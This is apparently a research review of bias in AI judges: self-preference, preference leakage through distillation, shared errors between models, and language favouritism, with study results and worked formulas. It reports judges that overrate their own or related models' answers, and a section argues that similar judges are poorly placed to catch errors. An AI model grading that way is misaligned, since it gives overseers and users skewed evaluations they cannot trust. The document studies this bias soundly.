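Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. For Qwen2.5-32B in mathematics, the rate fell from 71% to 56%, and it was 35% for a version trained for long reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit once they subtracted the votes for other models' wrong answers. In mathematics, reasoning lowered the remaining excess from 12 to 8 points for Qwen2.5-32B but raised it from 9 to 19 for Qwen2.5-7B. In the IFEval study, more reasoning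 raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to 92%, but its self ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. Reasoning seems to help judges catch mistakes in general, but it does not reliably reduce their bias towards their own answers.

### When a panel's vote replaces the truth

No program can check whether a medical answer is tactful or recommends emergency care clearly enough. For HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues therefore used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the correct grade. They subtracted the panel's score for each candidate from each judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all candidates to remove that judge's general leniency. The results are in points on a 100-point scale.

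| Judge | Shift for itself | Shift for relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +10.9 | +8.5 (Gemma 3 12B), +5.8 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| GPT-5 | +4.6 | −1.5 (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.6 | +1.7 (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.5 | +0.6 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.2 | +0.4 (Llama 4 Scout) |

GPT-5's bonus for itself is larger than the 2.5 points that separated the second- and third-placed candidates, but it did not extend to the related model. Gemma 3 4B favoured its whole family. It raised the two Llama candidates, which had the lowest scores of all, by only 0.5 and 1.6 points, so the result isn't explained by the possibility that a weak judge might raise all poor candidates because it can't tell good answers from bad. Newer models also favour themselves in medicine. Ansari and colleagues had eight models play the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, and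 on average the judges ranked their own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than the other judges did.

Treating a panel's vote as the truth tends to hide favouritism, because each judge's family has a vote. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B wrongly passes one of its own answers and the other four judges split evenly. Its vote breaks the tie, so the panel passes the answer too and the mistake isn't counted. When Pombal and colleagues removed each judge's family from the panel, GPT-OSS-120B's self ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. Most other judges' ratios hardly changed.

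The panel could also make a judge look too generous. GPT-5 had the best HealthBench score of the twelve candidates and was not on the panel, so it may have correctly credited strengths in its own answers that the five judges missed. The two Claude judges also scored GPT-5's answers higher than the panel did, by 1.0 and 1.9 points after the correction for leniency. Some of GPT-5's 4.6-point bonus may be deserved.

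## Ties through training data and shared mistakes

Grouping models by developer misses the ties that distillation creates when one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. Researchers have deliberately distilled models to test whether a judge favours those trained on its own outputs. They have also measured how often two models make the same mistakes, regardless of whether one was trained on the other's outputs.

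### Models that learn from competitors

In distillation, a student model learns from answers supplied by a teacher model. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. A study that groups models by family would count all these students as Qwen models, although part of what they learned came from OpenAI's models.

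In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese firms of distilling American models on a large scale. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne.

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that student models often keep recognisable traces of their teachers, so two models may agree because they inherited the same habits. Students can inherit opinions as well as writing style. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained teachers towards the opinions of different demographic groups, then had them label ordinary task data. Students trained only on those labels moved towards their own teacher's opinions in every combination the researchers tried.

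### A score for preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour such students. Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a student because the student's training data came from the judge or from a model related to it. The team distinguishes three ties between the judge and the model that wrote the data:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through further training of its weights or through training on its outputs.
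- They belong to the same family.

Researchers gave the same 30,000 prompts to three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained one copy of Mistral 7B and one copy of Qwen 2.5 14B on each teacher's answers. They used versions of these student models without instruction training, because the instruction-trained versions might already have learned from other companies' models. The three students of each type therefore differed only in their teacher. The students answered questions from two public test sets, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805), and the teachers then judged the answers in pairs.

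The table shows one such contest, between two Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Judge | Wins for GPT-4o's student | Wins for Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 45.95% | 54.05% |

For each student, the leakage score takes the win rate from its own teacher, subtracts the average of the two judges and divides by that average. It then averages the two results:

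score = ½ × [(55.1 − 45.95)/45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05)/54.05] = 18.4%

This is not a number of percentage points. Each teacher's verdicts put its own student 9.15 points above the average, and dividing by an average near 50% roughly doubles that. If there are no ties, the formula simplifies to

score = d / (4m(1 − m))

where d is the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, and m is that student's average win rate. For evenly matched students, the score equals d, which is 18.3 points here. If one student won 80% of the time on average, the same gap would produce a score of 28.6%, so lopsided contests exaggerate the leakage.

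The 9.15 points compare with about 5 points in the four-family panel of Awuni and colleagues, where judges supported their own families by that much above the mean. Judges can apparently favour a student from another company at least as much as a model from their own family, though the models and questions were different.

### Not every teacher favoured its student

| Student | Teachers and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
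|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

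Only the pairs that include Gemini show leakage. On Arena-Hard, the leakage was statistically significant for all of these pairs but not for the pairs of GPT-4o and Llama. The significance test resampled the prompts, so it does not account for chance differences between training runs.

GPT-4o and Llama may both be biased towards their students despite a score near zero, because the score is also near zero when two judges share a taste and overrate both students. When Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a teacher and judge, its average scores were 10% to 15% when paired with GPT-4o or Gemini, but −3.5% and 0.9% when paired with Llama. The score therefore reflects how much two judges' tastes differ, but doesn't identify which judge is biased. Three people also compared the students' answers to 100 questions, so that each judge could be checked against their majority verdicts. Gemini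 was the most biased towards its students and Llama the least.

### Which ties matter most

To compare ties, the team varied the link between judge and training data, using Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families throughout.

| Tie between the judge and the model that wrote the data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
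| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers wrote a new set of answers, and a fresh Mistral model was trained on those. GPT-4o then judged the fresh model. Although GPT-4o had written none of the fresh model's training data, the leakage was almost as large as with direct training. Using different prompts for the second round did not reduce it.

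Favouritism was weaker when the judge and the teacher were only from the same model family. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the same-series test, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged them in the other. Some of the drop may be because the older judges were less skilled, since erratic verdicts push every win rate towards 50% and the score towards zero. The comparison also uses only one pair of teachers. But judges favoured their students' students more than the students of other models in their family, so the source of the training data seems to matter more than who developed the model.

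Leakage also depends on the amount of teacher data and the training method. The team replaced part of the teacher's data with human-written answers or with answers from a mix of other models. Leakage grew with the teacher's share, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. The score was 23.6% when the student learned to imitate the teacher's text. It fell to 5.2% when the teacher only picked the better of two answers and the student learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation. Students that only saw four of the teacher's answers in their prompt scored −2.7%. Most of the leakage in this experiment therefore came from learning to write like the teacher.

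Judges tended to favour smaller students slightly more. For Llama 3 students, the average score fell from 26.8% at one billion parameters to 23.4% at eight billion. The pattern for Qwen students was less regular.

### Why this bias is hard to detect

Researchers can avoid self-preference by excluding the judge's own answers, but to find preference leakage they need to know what the candidate model learned from, and most developers don't publish their training data. Known cases include public leaderboards, where Li and colleagues found GPT-4 judging models distilled from the GPT series, such as Vicuna. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, one of these leaderboards, than on LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 ranked one place higher. With so few models, differences of about one place are weak evidence of bias.

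Asking a judge which answer came from its own student is also unreliable. Shown two answers, GPT-4o picked its own student's 52.0% of the time and Gemini 44.2%, both close to a coin toss. Llama did so only 29.8% of the time, well below chance. But a small text classifier identified which of the three teachers had trained a student 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The answers therefore carried traces of the teacher that the judges could not report.

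Comparing judges with one another can also fail, because a student may have learned from several of them. Suppose n judges mark the student, k of them supplied its training data, and each of those k adds f points. A leave-one-judge-out comparison then gives each of them a premium of

f × (n − k)/(n − 1)

The table applies this to a panel of four judges that each add 0.6 points for their own student.

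| Judges that taught the student | Measured premium of each teacher | Measured premium of each other judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | (none left) |

If three of the four judges on the panel are teachers, the only fair judge stands out most and looks harsh. If all four are teachers, their favouritism becomes part of the candidate effect and looks like quality. A researcher can drop known siblings from the baseline, as with the medical judges above, but can't do the same with undisclosed teachers.

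### Measuring similarity by shared mistakes

Where the training history is secret, researchers can still compare what models do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure functional similarity with multiple-choice questions. Agreement alone would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the result:

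similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to the probability it gives to each option. Here is a worked example from the paper, with two questions and two options.

| Question | Correct option | Model 1 (A, B) | Model 2 (A, B) | Observed agreement |
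|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 |
| 2 | B | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 |

The average observed agreement is 0.61. Model 1 gives the correct option an average probability of (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, and model 2 gives it (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55. Two unrelated models with these averages would both be right with probability 0.55 × 0.55 and both wrong with probability 0.45 × 0.45, so chance agreement is 0.505. The similarity is (0.61 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or 0.21.

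When there are more than two options, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. The formula assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly, so it divides the both-wrong term by the number of wrong options. A similarity of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models with the same accuracies would, and higher values mean they share more mistakes.

Both models in the example prefer option A each time, so a measure based only on their choices would rate them as identical. The lower value of 0.21 reflects their uncertainty. Oddly, this means that a model that gave the correct one of two options a probability of 0.6 on every question would have a similarity of 0 with an exact copy of itself.

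### Do judges favour similar models?

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 candidate models, using 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard questions in 14 fields. Each candidate answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure the candidate's similarity to the judge. The judge marked each free-text answer right or wrong without seeing the correct answer, and the share it marked right is the candidate's judgment score.

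Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 (an appendix gives 0.90). Much of this difference in scores could be deserved, because a capable judge resembles other capable models, whose answers are more often right. To account for this, the team calculated partial correlations. They predicted both the judgment score and the similarity from the graded model's accuracy, then correlated what the predictions left unexplained.

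| Judge | Relatives among the candidates | Partial correlation | Rise in judgment score per 0.1 of similarity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.65 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 0.65 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5 | 0.65 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.60 | 5.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 0 | 0.60 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 0.45 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13 | 0.43 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13 | 0.42 | 4.7 |
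| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 0.35 | 4.9 |

All nine were statistically significant, though the 95% interval for Llama 3.3 70B runs from 0.03 to 0.60. Similarity had less effect on the larger judges' scores, which followed accuracy more closely.

The regressions have no separate term for family, so in most rows similarity could be standing in for family membership. For example, a third of the other candidates that each Qwen judge marked were Qwen models. Ministral 8B is the exception, because no other Mistral model was among the candidates. Its partial correlation was still 0.60, which is the study's best evidence that the pattern extends beyond families.

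### Is accuracy a sufficient control?

Accuracy is an incomplete control here because the team measured it on multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning, whereas the judges marked free-text answers that candidates gave after reasoning step by step. The instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models did particularly well in free text compared with their multiple-choice results. Five of the nine judges belong to these two groups, so some of the extra credit they gave to similar models may have been deserved.

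This weakens the paper's opening example. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had the higher multiple-choice accuracy (51% against 41%). Qwen2.5-7B may have done better in free text than its 41% suggests. Goel and colleagues also had five judges mark the free-text answers against the correct answers, and those marks would make a better control. The problem could affect the Ministral result too, because Ministral 8B is instruction-tuned and may resemble other instruction-tuned models.

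The similarity measure has a related weakness, since its chance term treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose two models answer independently, and each is right on 90% of the easy half of a ten-option test and 30% of the hard half. Each is right 60% of the time overall, so the formula puts chance agreement at 38%. They actually agree on 48% of questions because both do better on the easy half, which gives them a similarity of 0.16 even though they answer independently.

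*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may prefer them for good reason. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that agreement can be called "too much" only relative to a researcher's choice of baseline for independence, models and questions. A different baseline could lower the measured similarity of two models even if their answers stayed the same.

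Similarity between a judge and the model it grades may still be harmful. Checks against the correct answers showed that the judges passed too many wrong ones, and a judge that would have made the same mistake is poorly equipped to catch it. But the partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 probably overstate the effect, and they can't establish its cause, which could be shared mistakes, a shared style or text that is easy for the judge to predict. A stricter test would use only wrong free-text answers and measure whether a judge passes them more often when it makes the same mistake.

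### Are models' mistakes becoming more alike?

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity to the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. If the trend continues, judges will become more likely to make the same mistakes as the models they grade, even when the two come from different developers.

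The trend also appeared when the team counted only the option each model chose, so growing confidence does not explain it. Similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions and rose slightly on the hardest, which suggests that difficulty is not the main explanation either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* supports the finding with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate was substantially higher for accurate models and for models that share a developer or base architecture.

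Instruction training seems to contribute to similarity between models from different developers. Falcon's developer has a 7-billion-parameter model with the standard transformer design and another with an alternative design called Mamba. Before instruction training, the Falcon transformer was more similar to the Mamba model (0.06) than to Llama (0.04) or Mistral (0.02). Afterwards, it was more similar to Llama (0.17) and Mistral (0.16) than to the Mamba model (0.11). Developers may have used similar instruction data, which could include answers from the same teacher models. The comparison involves only a few models, but it is a clear case where grouping models by developer would miss the most similar ones.

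Work from 2026 finds shared errors in newer judges as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so together the judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The problem affected both open-weight and frontier models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), errors remained correlated when the researchers switched to each vendor's more capable model. The researchers could not tell how much of the correlation came from shared training and how much from other causes, such as disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference.

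A more striking but less informative result comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The paper defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All three models face the same outcomes, and this alone can make their errors highly correlated. If half the events happened and two models made unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.80.

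These results show that errors are still correlated, but not whether the correlation has grown since 2025. Testing that would require applying one measure to successive generations of models on the same questions, and differences in accuracy would still complicate the comparison. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula by which an underlying correlation of 0.5 on yes-or-no questions produces a similarity of 0.33 for two models that are right half the time, but 0.25 for two that are right 90% of the time. The measure could therefore fall as models approach perfect scores, even if their remaining mistakes were just as closely linked.

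## Language as an in-group

Judges may also favour answers in the language they know best, whoever developed the candidate. Research on multilingual judging often runs three claims together:

1. A judge is less accurate in some languages than in others.
2. Judges in general prefer answers in a particular language.
3. A judge prefers the language its developer trained it on most.

Only the third claim describes in-group favouritism. The first is about skill, and the second is about a bias that judges share regardless of where they come from. There is good evidence for the first claim, contradictory evidence for the second and almost none for the third.

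### The comparison that would show it

Testing the third claim requires two judges of different origin and the same answer in two languages. In this invented example, the judges score both versions out of 10.

| Judge | Chinese version | English version | Chinese minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 7.9 | 7.3 | +0.6 |
| Made in the US | 6.7 | 6.5 | +0.2 |

The Chinese judge is about a point more lenient overall, which drops out of the last column. Both judges scored the Chinese version higher, which could be a preference they share or a sign that the Chinese version reads better. Subtracting one gap from the other, as in the two-judge grids above, removes that too:

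home-language favour = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points

As before, the figure combines both judges' favouritism, so the Chinese judge might favour Chinese by 0.4, the American judge might favour English by 0.4, or each might favour its own language by 0.2.

Uneven language skill can produce the same pattern without any favouritism. A judge that reads a language poorly misses both merits and faults, so its scores move towards the middle of the scale. Suppose two judges, each with a different first language, grade an answer that deserves a 9. Each gives it 9 in its own language and 8 in the other. Subtracting the score in the second judge's language from the score in the first's gives gaps of +1 and −1, a difference of 2 points. If the answer deserved a 3, each judge would give it 3 in its own language and 4 in the other, and the difference would be −2. A test should therefore include both good and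 bad answers, because real favouritism would produce a difference with the same sign for both.

Translation quality cancels out only if it affects both judges' scores equally. If every answer starts in English and the Chinese translation is clumsy, the judge that is better at Chinese may mark it down more, which would hide favouritism. Translating half the answers in each direction and using a translator unrelated to either judge would both help. As with model families, the test also needs several judges from each country.

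### Lower accuracy outside English

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on skill. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, they had seven judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to 11,478 exam questions, professionally translated from English into 14 languages. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps were larger in the humanities and social sciences than in science and mathematics. The judges' ranking hardly changed from one language to another, which makes a large home advantage in skill unlikely.

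Newer and smaller commercial models also do best in English. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) introduced Judge-LS, a test built from 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows its instruction objectively better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated each pair into Chinese and into a mix of Chinese and English. Four judges then compared the answers in both orders, and compared the better answer with its own translation, for a total of 13,408 judgments. All four were most accurate in English, and their accuracy was 2.7 to 6.0 percentage points lower in Chinese.

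Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed when the pair moved from English to Chinese or to the mixed form. Swapping the order of the two English answers changed 9.3% to 15.0% of verdicts, so changing the language affected verdicts about as much as changing the order. Yin did not test a reworded English version, so some of the verdicts that changed with the language may have changed with any rewording.

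The translations could also explain some of the lost accuracy. If GPT-4.1 Mini fixed a mistake in the weaker answer while translating it, even a perfect judge would appear less accurate. Yin told the model to preserve every error and, as a check, removed 19 suspicious items. 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still flipped, but no bilingual reader checked the full set.

An earlier study, *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), measured judges' consistency across languages. Five judges graded correct answers to parallel questions from five tasks, covering 25 languages in all. Agreement between languages averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement.

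However, kappa is misleading here because it can be low even when nearly all verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in a reading test and had a kappa of 0.14, which implies that it gave the same verdict in any two languages about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but the same calculation gives only 79% agreement. The study shows that verdicts on identical content vary with language, but it can't show favouritism, because a judge that rejects a correct answer in Thai may be biased against Thai or may have misread the answer.

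*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) reports a similar drop for a small Qwen judge, which preferred an original answer to a damaged copy 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. The test used only ten original answers per language, so it adds little evidence.

### Do judges share a favourite language?

Results differ between tests. In Yin's comparisons of an answer with its translation, the correct verdict was a tie, and the four judges called a tie 82% to 98% of the time. When they chose a winner, all four chose the Chinese version more often than the English one. Averaged across the judges, the Chinese version won 6.2% of comparisons and the English version won 1.8%.

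The preference for the Chinese versions may come from something other than the language itself. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote all the Chinese text, so judges that generally prefer model-written prose would favour the Chinese versions, and GPT-4.1 Mini, when it was the judge, was choosing between the original and its own wording. Judges may also prefer the style of translated text. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports this bias in GPT-4o and finds it strongest in low-resource languages.

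Zhou, Luo and colleagues found the opposite bias when they made judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured English answers. They measured the bias as the difference between a judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English and its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English but only 70% of the time when it is in Swahili favours English by 20 points.

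When the question was in the same language as the non-English answer, the judges differed. Aya Expanse 32B still favoured the English answer for almost every language tested, while M-Prometheus 14B favoured the non-English answer for almost every language. Both models were trained specifically for multilingual use, so such training doesn't determine which language a judge favours. The difference also suggests that some of the apparent preference for English is a preference for answers in the language of the question. A user might reasonably share that preference, although the judges were prompted to disregard language.

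A third pattern appears when judges score one answer at a time. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested four prompted judges and four reward models, which are trained to output a score directly, on the same content in 23 languages. They describe the translations as professional and human-checked. On a 1-to-5 scale, the prompted judges gave Hindi an average of 3.71, English 3.25 and Italian 3.20. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores, especially from the reward models. GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern.

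Score shifts between languages matter when one threshold applies to every language. One reward model, tested on safety questions, ranked answers correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed the same threshold. Adjusting the scores for each language cut such gaps by 61% on average. The adjustment depends on software that identifies the language, and a standard tool mislabelled 44% of prompts that wrapped Hindi content in English.

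The team links the higher scores to uncertainty, but many of them may come from the judge misreading the answers. The answers the team scored were the worse ones from each pair, so a judge that overlooked faults in a less familiar language would score them too high. Fu and Liu's study used correct answers, where overlooking merits can only lower the score. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite that study among several that found lower scores for low-resource languages. The two sets of results may not conflict, since misreading would produce both.

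### Is the preference really about fluency?

A judge might favour English because English text is easier for it to predict. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues compared each judge's preference between two answers with the difference in perplexity between them. Judges tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity explained roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

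Adding the answer's language to the regression improved the prediction most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese. M-Prometheus, for instance, favoured an English answer more strongly when the competing answer was in Chinese than when it was also in English, even at the same difference in perplexity.

This is decent evidence that predictability isn't the whole explanation, but it probably overstates the remaining effect of language. GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers to match each judge's style before the team measured their perplexity, and the team acknowledges that this added noise. As with noisy human ratings, that noise can inflate the regression's estimate of the other effect, which here is language.

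### Do judges favour their developer's language?

Yin's results allow a rough comparison of one Chinese judge with three American ones. The table shows how often each judge preferred one version of an answer to its exact translation.

| Judge | Made in | Preferred Chinese | Preferred English | Lead for Chinese, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 1.8% | 0.7% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 4.3% | 3.1% | +1.2 |
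| GPT-4.1 Mini | US | 3.7% | 0.7% | +3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | US | 15.0% | 2.6% | +12.4 |

DeepSeek has the smallest lead for Chinese, whereas home-language favouritism would give it the largest. Its lead is 4.4 points below the average for the American models, or 1.0 point below excluding Claude. But DeepSeek chose a winner in only about 21 of 838 comparisons, so the test could easily miss a modest preference. DeepSeek also lost the least accuracy in Chinese, 2.7 points against an average of 4.9 for the other three. It might be more skilled in its home language, though it was also the most accurate judge in English.

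The scores published by Zhou, Resck and colleagues come closer to the ideal comparison. These are averages over their four types of task.

| Judge | Made in | Chinese | English | Chinese minus English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | China | 3.14 | 2.97 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | US | 3.46 | 3.28 | +0.18 |

The difference of the differences is −0.01 points, which is no sign of favouritism. It ranged from −0.16 to +0.14 across the four types of task, so the data are compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.2 points in either direction. Because all the answers were poor, Qwen might also have spotted more of the faults in the Chinese ones, which would offset any favour it showed them. The other two prompted judges differed far more, with Aya scoring Chinese about a quarter of a point above English and M-Prometheus scoring it about a quarter of a point below.

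The results for the reward models suggest, if anything, the opposite of in-group favouritism. The one built on Qwen, a Chinese model, was the only one of the four to score Chinese below English on average. However, a reward model's origin is harder to define, because one team can train it on another company's base model.

Only one of these studies has several judges from each country, and it tests ratings of images. In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), three American and three Chinese models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, rated 626 images of food, clothing and buildings from 1 to 5. Five American and five Chinese raters scored the same images. Compared with the American models' ratings, the Chinese models' ratings leaned towards the Chinese raters' scores over the American raters', but only by about 0.10 points. Writing the prompt in Chinese instead of English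 made almost no difference.

Even this small effect is uncertain. It was highly significant when the researchers measured the distance between ratings (p = 0.0000004) but not when they used correlations (p = 0.52), and the smaller p-value applies only to these six models. The effect appeared mainly on Chinese images, which Chinese raters scored higher than American raters did, so Chinese models would also have produced it just by giving slightly higher marks. A real preference for Chinese food or clothing would still not show that the models prefer answers written in Chinese.

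The only evidence for the third claim is a small and doubtful effect on images. Two comparisons of written answers don't show the effect, but each includes only one prompted Chinese judge, so they can't rule it out. A developer's country is also only a rough guide to training data, since a Chinese company's model may well have been trained on more English than Chinese.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet advise on universities, travel and relocation in six languages. The models tended to rate a country's institutions higher when the conversation was in that country's language. GPT-3.5, for example, gave Tsinghua University 10 out of 10 in Chinese and 7 in English. After an adjustment for how generous it was in each language, GPT-4 rated Chinese universities 0.52 points higher in Chinese than its average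 across languages. For American universities in English, the difference was 0.01 points. All three models are American, so the tilt towards China came from the language of the conversation and not from the developer's nationality.

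## Why judges favour related models

A judge could favour a related model's answer because it recognises the author, finds the text easy to predict, shares the author's standards or blind spots, or reacts to a name attached to the answer. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Favour should grow with | Favour should disappear when | Why it would reach relatives |
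|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The judge's skill at spotting its own text | The judge can't tell who wrote the answer | The judge mistakes a relative's text for its own |
| Predictability | The probability the judge gives to the text | Both answers are equally predictable | Relatives write alike |
| Shared standards or blind spots | The overlap in what judge and author value or get wrong | Judge and author value and miss different things | Relatives had similar training |
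| Stated name | A label that ties the answer to the judge | Nobody names the author | The label carries a family name |

Most experiments test judges on their own answers, so they are only indirect evidence about relatives.

### Does the judge recognise the author?

The idea that recognition drives self-preference goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its summary with one by a person or another model, and was asked separately which summary it had written and which it preferred. GPT-4 correctly identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time and had the strongest preference for them. Llama 2 was close to chance at identifying its own summaries and showed almost no preference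 for them.

Three models are too few to establish a pattern, so the team changed how well a model recognised its own summaries. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from half of the articles, with the model's own summary as the right answer, and tested them on the other half. They also trained copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on CNN/DailyMail. Each score is the average confidence that GPT-3.5 placed in its own summary, and 0.5 means no preference.

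| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | "Which did you write?" | "Which do you prefer?" |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| The longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The recognition and preference scores changed together, which the team takes as evidence, though not proof, that recognition causes self-preference. But the last two rows suggest a simpler explanation. Training on length or vowels, which have nothing to do with authorship, changed both scores by similar amounts. The two questions came in nearly identical prompts, and both asked for only a "1" or "2", so the training may have taught GPT-3.5 a single rule for choosing, which it applied to both questions.

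Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by testing judges that had no extra training. They asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer, then calculated the self ratio separately for the answers the judges claimed and those they denied writing. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for claimed answers and 0.72 for denied ones. On IFEval, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, a difference within the margin of error. The code result is the best evidence for recognition, but judges may instead be more likely to claim a program because they rate it as correct.

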